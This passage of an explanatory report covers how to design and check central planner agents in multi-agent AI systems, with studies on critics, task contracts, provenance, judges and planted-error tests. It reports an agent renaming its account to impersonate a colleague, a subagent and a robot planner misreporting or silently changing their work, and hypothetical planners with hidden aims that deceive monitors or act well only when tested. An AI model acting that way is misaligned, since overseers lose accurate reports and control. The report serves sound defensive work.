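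### What does a different model add?

Testing whether diversity helps requires comparing mixed teams with teams of copies of one model on the same budget. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of small models, found that debate in mixed teams corrected 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% in teams of copies. This is good evidence that different models can correct each other's mistakes. Across the study's 23 models, though, debate among copies did no better than a vote on nine separate answers, and on one task it did worse.

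According to *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), teams of different models mostly did no better than the best team of copies of a single model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with a Qwen model and found that their errors were less correlated than those of Llama copies, but voting improved by only 0.3 points. Adding a different model may not improve a vote if that model is weaker, because it brings its own mistakes.

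There is better evidence that diversity helps in review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviewers from other model families with the original model in a fresh session. The best outside reviewer found 58% of factual errors, compared with 48% for the fresh session. But the worst found only 35%, so replacing the original model with a weaker reviewer could make review worse.

The result also depended on the type of work. On code, the outside reviewer found slightly more of the errors (40% against 37%), but 36% of its complaints were correct, compared with 47% for the fresh session. Someone who had to investigate every complaint might reasonably prefer the fresh session.

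*Hard2Verify* (2025) also found that ability matters. On difficult maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't identify the errors of stronger models, although it came from a different company. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed errors most often in Gemini's answers, so GPT-5 had more trouble finding another company's errors than its own.

A critic's assignment can also affect how well it keeps to its role. *When Roles Fail* (2026) reports that models assigned to defend a political statement often abandoned the role when a fact contradicted the statement, while models assigned to criticize a statement kept to their role better. In the payments investigation, an agent told to defend the certificate theory might stop defending it after reading the briefing's false claim that someone had checked the certificates. An agent told to attack the network theory would probably keep to its role longer,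 and it might ask why payments had worked until midnight.

Companies already sell critics from other model families. GitHub (2026) offers an experimental feature called Rubber Duck, in which a second model reviews a programming agent's plans and work at key points, including before the agent carries out a plan. Since May 2026, GitHub has offered a Claude critic for sessions led by a GPT model, as well as the reverse.

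### A team of rivals

In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate system for financial analysis, built by their company, Isotopes AI. A planner writes a plan and the tests that the results must pass, and the user approves both. Other agents do the work. Critics from different AI providers then review the result, and any of them can veto it and send it back.

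In 522 sessions with customers, 130 results passed on the first attempt. Critics sent work back in the other 392, where users accepted the final result in 351 and rejected it in 41. Repeated attempts accounted for 38.6% of the cost of the sessions that needed them. These figures don't show how many results were correct, because both users and critics can misjudge a result.

The researchers also gave the system and a single agent the same accounting task, which contained a $40 discrepancy. The system found it in 18 of 20 runs and the single agent in 6 of 10. With so few runs, chance could explain the gap. In another small test, they asked the single agent to verify its work in five runs where its answer was right, and it switched to a wrong answer in three. A critic that hadn't seen the agent's earlier reasoning might have done better.

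It isn't clear that using different providers helped, because the researchers didn't test critics that ran on the same model as the workers. The improvement could also have come from the team having more attempts than the single agent, or from the critics having specialized instructions and seeing the results of running the code. For example, a rule that every invoice must have a number may do more than a different model to help a critic notice when one is missing.

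The 41 rejected results are more relevant to planners. Some came from correct work on a misunderstood request. The critics had judged the work against tests that the planner wrote, so they could approve a correct answer to the wrong question.

Even a second planner built on a very different model can't help much if it reads the same misleading evidence as the first. If an attacker has put a false note in the maintenance records, it may mislead two careful planners from different companies. The second planner would be more useful if it started from the server's error messages instead, even as a copy of the first.

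A model from a second company is more valuable if the first planner has aims of its own. A copy of the planner might share those aims and approve a briefing designed to hide the expired certificate. A model with different training would be less likely to do so, but it would still need to see the logs, because the first planner could write a briefing that looked reasonable.

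## How should a central planner be designed and checked?

A second planner, like most other checks, helps little if it receives only what the first planner passes on. A company that relies on a planner should therefore ensure that someone else can read the original request and the raw evidence, and can stop the work. The company can do this at several points in a run, usually with little effort.

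Wang and colleagues offer the best guide to which measures matter. For each of their 95 failed runs, they listed every kind of control that could have detected the error and acted on it, then picked the most direct one.

| Control | Could have reached | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads unused evidence | 74% | 12% |
| Task contract | 67% | 18% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 18% |
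| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% | 15% |
| Provenance (a record of where each statement came from) | 38% | 21% |
| Human review | 33% | 0% |

These are Claude's judgements about written records, and the researchers didn't rerun any team with a control in place. A judge counts as reaching a run if the evidence was there to read, but a real judge might have overlooked it just as the agents did. The percentages can't be added because most runs appear in several rows. The judge and the task contract, for example, overlap in at least 39 runs.

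### Before the planner briefs anyone

A task contract is a fixed statement of the goal, limits and acceptance test, written before work starts. For the payments investigation, the engineer might write:

- Goal: find out why card payments are failing.
- Limits: agents may read any log, but may not change settings or restart the payment server.
- Acceptance test: the explanation accounts for failures that began exactly at midnight, and a test payment succeeds after the engineer applies the fix.

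The contract doesn't mention the network. A planner that blamed the network would still have to explain why payments worked until midnight. Subagents could also read the rule about restarts even if the planner left it out of their briefings.

The engineer should write the acceptance test rather than approve one written by the planner, because the planner's test may check for the wrong thing, as could happen in the Isotopes AI system. Software should also prevent the planner from changing the contract later.

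Wang and colleagues describe a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. An enforced contract that let the agent read the staff directory but not edit it would have prevented the renaming.

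Writing a contract takes a few minutes, and the user needs a way to amend it if the goal changes. The bigger risk is that a false statement in the contract would reach every agent, so the contract shouldn't include a theory about the cause.

The planner should also send the user's own words to every subagent, because planners often add details when they rewrite a request. In tests by Stojanovska and colleagues, GPT-5 specified the type of work, such as a novel, in up to 98% of its requests about older books. Wrong additions did less harm when a single agent ran its own searches, because it could still compare its assumptions with the results. A subagent that has the original question can do part of the same checking.

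This adds very little overhead, though a company may need to remove private details from the message first. Subagents also need instructions for handling a conflict, such as reporting any mismatch between the request and the assignment before starting work.

Users can catch some errors themselves if they see the plan early enough. One system draws the plan as a diagram, with a box for each subtask and arrows showing which results it needs. The user can edit the boxes, or run them one at a time and inspect each result. For example, an engineer who saw nine boxes, all about the network, might well ask why none of them covered the payment server.

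### In the briefing

A briefing should label each statement as a sourced fact, an assumption or a guess. The team relies on an assumption without checking it, whereas a guess is something the team is supposed to test. The payments briefing might look like this:

| Statement | Label | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments began to fail at midnight | Fact | Engineer's message |
| The company changed its network that evening | Fact | Change log |
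| Someone checked all the certificates that morning | Assumption | None found |
| The network change broke payments | Guess | Planner's theory |

If a briefing gives the source of each fact, a subagent that finds a rejected certificate can see that the briefing has no evidence against a certificate problem. Software can enforce part of this practice by rejecting any "fact" entered without a source. Wang and colleagues judged provenance to be the most direct control in 20 runs, more runs than for any other measure. Most of those 20 runs had begun with an invented fact.

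The planner should check any assumption it can verify quickly before sending it to subagents. Checking the certificate's expiry date would have made the payments investigation unnecessary.

Labels help only if agents keep them at each handoff. In one run of HyperAgent, a programming system with a planner, a subagent had to test a fix for a chart-drawing program. Its test opened a window that someone needed to operate by hand, so the only output was a message about fonts. The subagent reported that the problem "has been resolved", but ended its report with "The above output is just an example". The planner thanked it for running the test and closed the task.

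A fixed report format makes such a qualification harder to lose. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a commercial system, Leni, whose subagents return a value, a citation, a confidence flag and the type of any error. The planner compares each record with the original task before continuing. On GAIA, a set of research questions, the planner changed its plan in about 38% of tasks, mostly because a source had failed. This shows that it responds to reported failures, which is easier than spotting its own false beliefs.

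Provenance doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, because a misled planner could correctly cite the false note that an attacker added to the maintenance records. The citation would at least help the engineer later find the note and every conclusion that depended on it. A planner with aims of its own might label a lie as a fact and cite a document that doesn't support it, so someone has to check a sample of the sources.

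### While the subagents work

Some subagents should receive the raw problem without the planner's theory. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles this way. Its planner gives every analyst agent a neutral record of the incident and access to the code and logs. One analyst reconstructs the timeline, another looks for alternative explanations, a third traces the code and a fourth examines recent changes to it. If the original fault report named a suspected cause, a fifth agent evaluates it so that the other four don't have to start from it.

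The same arrangement would suit the payments investigation, where the planner's theory is also a suspected cause. But subagents without a theory have more possibilities to check, and they lose the benefit of a planner that is usually right. A company might therefore leave two of its nine subagents unbriefed.

Objections should go to someone other than the planner, such as the engineer or a separate agent that can pause the job, so that the planner doesn't judge complaints about its own work. AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends a dedicated arbiter that acts only when there is a conflict and refers the conflicts it can't resolve to a person. The guide's arbiter is meant for agents that compete for the same resource, but an arbiter could also handle disputes about a briefing if it can read the evidence behind them.

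Mistaken objections can do damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that spoil correct work after someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. An objection should therefore trigger a check before any change. If a subagent reports a rejected certificate, the arbiter should look up the expiry date while the network search continues.

### When the planner merges the reports

By this stage the system often has the evidence it needs, so an independent judge should look for what the planner left out. The judge should read the task contract, the subagents' full reports and the underlying logs before it sees the planner's conclusion, then list anything in them that contradicts that conclusion. In the payments investigation, the list would include the midnight start and the rejected certificate.

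An experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports giving the judge its own route to the evidence. When they damaged messages between agents, flat teams completed 53% of tasks, compared with about 3% for chains and hierarchies. The flat teams did better mainly because their agents could get the evidence another way. This second route helped almost only when the fault affected evidence on its way to a verifier or decision-maker. When the fault affected instructions, the teams differed by less than one percentage point. The second route also failed when the same fault affected both routes.

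The judge should count independent sources rather than agents. Wang and colleagues cite Luca Zanolini's 2026 study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way to fool the monitors used a source they shared. A rule that counted sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes was equally safe but blocked 7.4%.

If the evidence contradicts the planner's theory, the planner has to revise the theory as well as its next step. In the failed runs, new plans usually kept the old theory. Software could require the planner to name the statement now in doubt, withdraw it from every agent that received it, and propose alternatives. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how models diagnose faults in cloud services, suggests a minimum of two reasonable alternatives. It counts a model as anchored on one cause if the model goes straight to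 a conclusion with fewer.

A stopping rule can force this revision. For instance, after nine empty searches, the payments planner might have to question its theory before sending any subagent back to search the network. This rule leads to some repeated work, and the planner will sometimes drop a correct theory because a subagent missed something.

### Before an action that nobody can undo

Software should check an irreversible action against fixed limits before the planner can carry it out. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), a study of a planner that directs a crew of robots, the system wrongly sent out 9 of 35 steps when nothing enforced its rules. When the same plans went through a fixed software gate, it blocked all 9, so the gate must have made the difference.

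A gate can't detect whether a permitted action serves the user's purpose. When the researchers asked for a red cube to be taken to a rooftop helipad that didn't exist, a planner with the full list of valid locations substituted the drop-off point without reporting the change. The command was valid, so a simple check would have passed it. Only someone who compared it with the original request would have noticed.

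A second planner or a person should check the central planner. A second planner should work from the request and the logs, and preferably run on a different model. A person should see the proposed action, the user's original words and the strongest evidence against going ahead. Without such evidence, human approval gives weak protection. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people oversaw a programming agent. The participants felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault.

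Approval also takes reviewers' time. Suppose 5% of proposed actions are wrong, and each review costs $50 and catches 80% of the wrong ones. Stopping one wrong action then costs an average of $50 / (0.05 × 0.80), or $1,250. The review pays for itself if a wrong action typically does more damage than that. Restarting the payment server at the busiest hour could easily do that much damage, but reading another log wouldn't.

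### The payments investigation again

With nine briefed subagents and a planner that wrote a bad briefing in 5% of jobs, the payments team was wrong 6.9% of the time. Suppose the company now takes two of the nine and gives them only the engineer's message and access to the logs. Each has an 80% chance of finding the real cause. If they work independently, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of jobs. If someone always acts on what they find, the share of jobs with an uncorrected bad briefing falls to

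0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

At least one of them finds the cause 96% of the time. If the company acts on their findings only half the time, it corrects 48% of the bad briefings, which leaves

0.05 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.026, or 2.6%.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions, as the table shows.

| Unbriefed subagents | Jobs with an uncorrected bad briefing |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Two, each 80% likely to find the cause, always heeded | 0.2% |
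| The same, but the second misses 60% of what the first misses | 0.6% |
| Two, each 60% likely, always heeded | 0.8% |
| Two, each 80% likely, heeded half the time | 2.6% |
| Three, each 80% likely, heeded half the time | 2.5% |
| Two, each 10% likely, always heeded | 4% |

A third unbriefed subagent adds almost nothing if the company ignores half of the findings. The measure also hardly helps when ability is low, as in the last row, which uses the 10% that the best planner's teams scored on SwarmBench's root-cause tasks.

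Reassigning two subagents leaves seven to vote. The whole team is then wrong 3.5% of the time if the company always listens to the unbriefed pair, and 5.8% of the time if it listens half the time. Both rates are lower than 6.9%, and neither requires extra agents.

False alarms are the main drawback. If an unbriefed subagent names a wrong cause whenever it misses the real one, at least one of the two would dispute 36% of the sound briefings. In 10,000 jobs, that comes to 3,420 false objections and 480 correct ones, so about seven out of eight objections would be wrong. This is tolerable if each objection leads to a quick check, but not if each one stops the job. The company could instead act only when both subagents reject the briefing. That would reduce false alarms to at most 380, but 180 jobs (1.8%) would still have an uncorrected bad briefing.

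### Testing a team with false briefings

The 80% and the 50% are invented, but a company can measure its own figures by planting errors:

1. Choose past jobs with a known answer, such as the certificate outage.
2. Write two briefings for each job, identical except that one contains a plausible false statement.
3. Run the team several times on both versions, in random order and with the same budget.
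4. Record whether any subagent noticed the false statement, whether it reported the problem, whether anyone acted on the report, and whether the final answer was right.

Runs with sound briefings show how often the team raises false alarms. In the other runs, the false statements have to be believable, because obvious faults make a team look better at catching errors than it is. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Obada Kraishan in which agents flagged an explicit tool error 91% of the time but a plausible wrong value only 59% of the time.

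*AgentCollabBench* (2026) has a useful scoring rule for such tests. An agent counts as having adopted a false fact if it builds on the fact in any way, even for one part of the job, but not if it merely quotes, questions or ignores it. For a planner-led team, engineers should score ignoring and questioning separately, because a subagent that silently ignores a false briefing may do its own job well while the other eight remain misled.

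Engineers can test the planner itself by planting the error in something it reads, such as the maintenance records, and seeing whether it labels the claim correctly and checks it. They should also test how it handles bad objections. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, the agent must decide how to respond to an accusation when its work is already correct. To find out whether a particular check works, engineers can run the same plans with and without it, as the robot researchers did.

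Showing that misses are rare takes many tests. A team that misses 5% of false briefings has a 4.6% chance of catching 60 in a row (0.95⁶⁰), so a perfect score on 60 tests is reasonable evidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 tests without a miss. Planted errors also don't measure how often the planner writes bad briefings in ordinary work, so someone still has to review a random sample of real jobs. A planner with aims of its own might behave well if it recognized a test, which is a reason to make the tests look like real jobs.

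Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that increase exposure to possible harm. The payments team could start with old records, move on to a copy of the system, and then read live logs for a few weeks before it gets permission to change anything.

### How little testing planners get

Developers currently test the model that plans an agent's work much less than the agent's tools. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined tests from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. Only about 5% of the sampled tests covered the model that interprets goals and makes plans, and about 1% covered prompts. Tools and similar components accounted for 30% of the tests in frameworks and 39% in applications. In older machine-learning software, developers typically devoted 24% to 30% of their tests to the model.

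Developers have a sensible reason to test prompts less than tools. A tool should return the same result every time, so a test can compare that result with the right answer, while a model may produce a different but equally good plan on each run. Still, the planner's briefings are prompts, which are among the parts that developers test least.

Testing of the code around the model has gaps too. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined ten widely used agent systems and sampled decision points where the program's next step depends on a model's output. Existing tests fully covered 14% of the 98 decision points that controlled orchestration and didn't cover 63% at all. They fully covered 38% of those that controlled tool use. Better coverage would catch code that sends a briefing to the wrong subagent, but it wouldn't catch a false briefing that the code delivers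 correctly.

Other studies report similar results. *FLARE* (2026) reports that developers of multi-agent systems tend to write only one or two test cases for the main function. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that developers rely mainly on conventional tests and check behaviour over several steps much less systematically. These studies mostly cover public code, and AI companies may test more in private.

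Methods for testing planners already exist. *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents through Synthesized User Inputs* (2024) introduced a program that writes requests with built-in constraints, works out which plans would satisfy them, and checks the agent's plan against those plans. The program uses only valid requests, so it tests whether a planner plans correctly from true information. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* records matching runs with and without a planted fault, but engineers still have to compare the two.

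AWS places scheduled fault-injection exercises at the fourth of its five maturity levels, and warns that teams that never test their backup arrangements discover the gaps during real incidents. Its exercises mainly cover agents that stop working, so a company should add some in which the planner keeps working but is wrong.

### How much checking is enough?

Few jobs need every measure. The table suggests a reasonable minimum, and each row adds to the ones above it. No trial has tested these combinations.

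| If the planner is wrong | Example | During the job | Before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose time | Searching logs | User's own words to every subagent; labelled briefings | No approval |
| The company loses money but can reverse the action | Changing a network setting | Task contract; two unbriefed subagents; independent judge | Software checks the limits; engineers have tested a way to undo the change |
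| The damage is large or hard to reverse | Restarting the payment server during trading hours | Objections go to a person; regular tests with planted errors | A second planner works from the logs, and a named person approves |
| People could die, or a country could suffer lasting harm | Redirecting power across a grid | Separate teams with separate sources of data; testing by outsiders | Two people who have seen the raw evidence approve; safety equipment stays outside the planner's control |

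A company should choose the row based on the worst action the planner can take, which may be much worse than anything the user asked for. A planner that only needs to search logs but has permission to restart servers belongs in the third row. Removing that permission is usually easier than adding the checks.

### Who should answer for the result?

The organization that uses a planner should answer for the planner's actions through a named person with the authority to stop it, because the planner itself can't pay compensation or lose its job. He et al. count clear accountability among the advantages of a central controller, and central control does make errors easier to trace. But a log may show that the planner wrote a false sentence without showing who chose to rely on that planner or who gave it permission to act.

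The named person has to be able to do the job. Someone who receives only the planner's summary and has two minutes to approve it can't reasonably take the blame for a hidden error. The manager who designed that process should take the blame. The model's developer should answer for faults it knew about and didn't disclose, and for false claims about how it tested the model.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a planner gives work to agents that belong to other companies. Reid and colleagues assume that one organization controls all the agents, and they leave that organization to decide how much risk is acceptable. When several companies are involved, they should agree before work starts on who can see the full record, who can halt the job, and who pays if the briefing was wrong.
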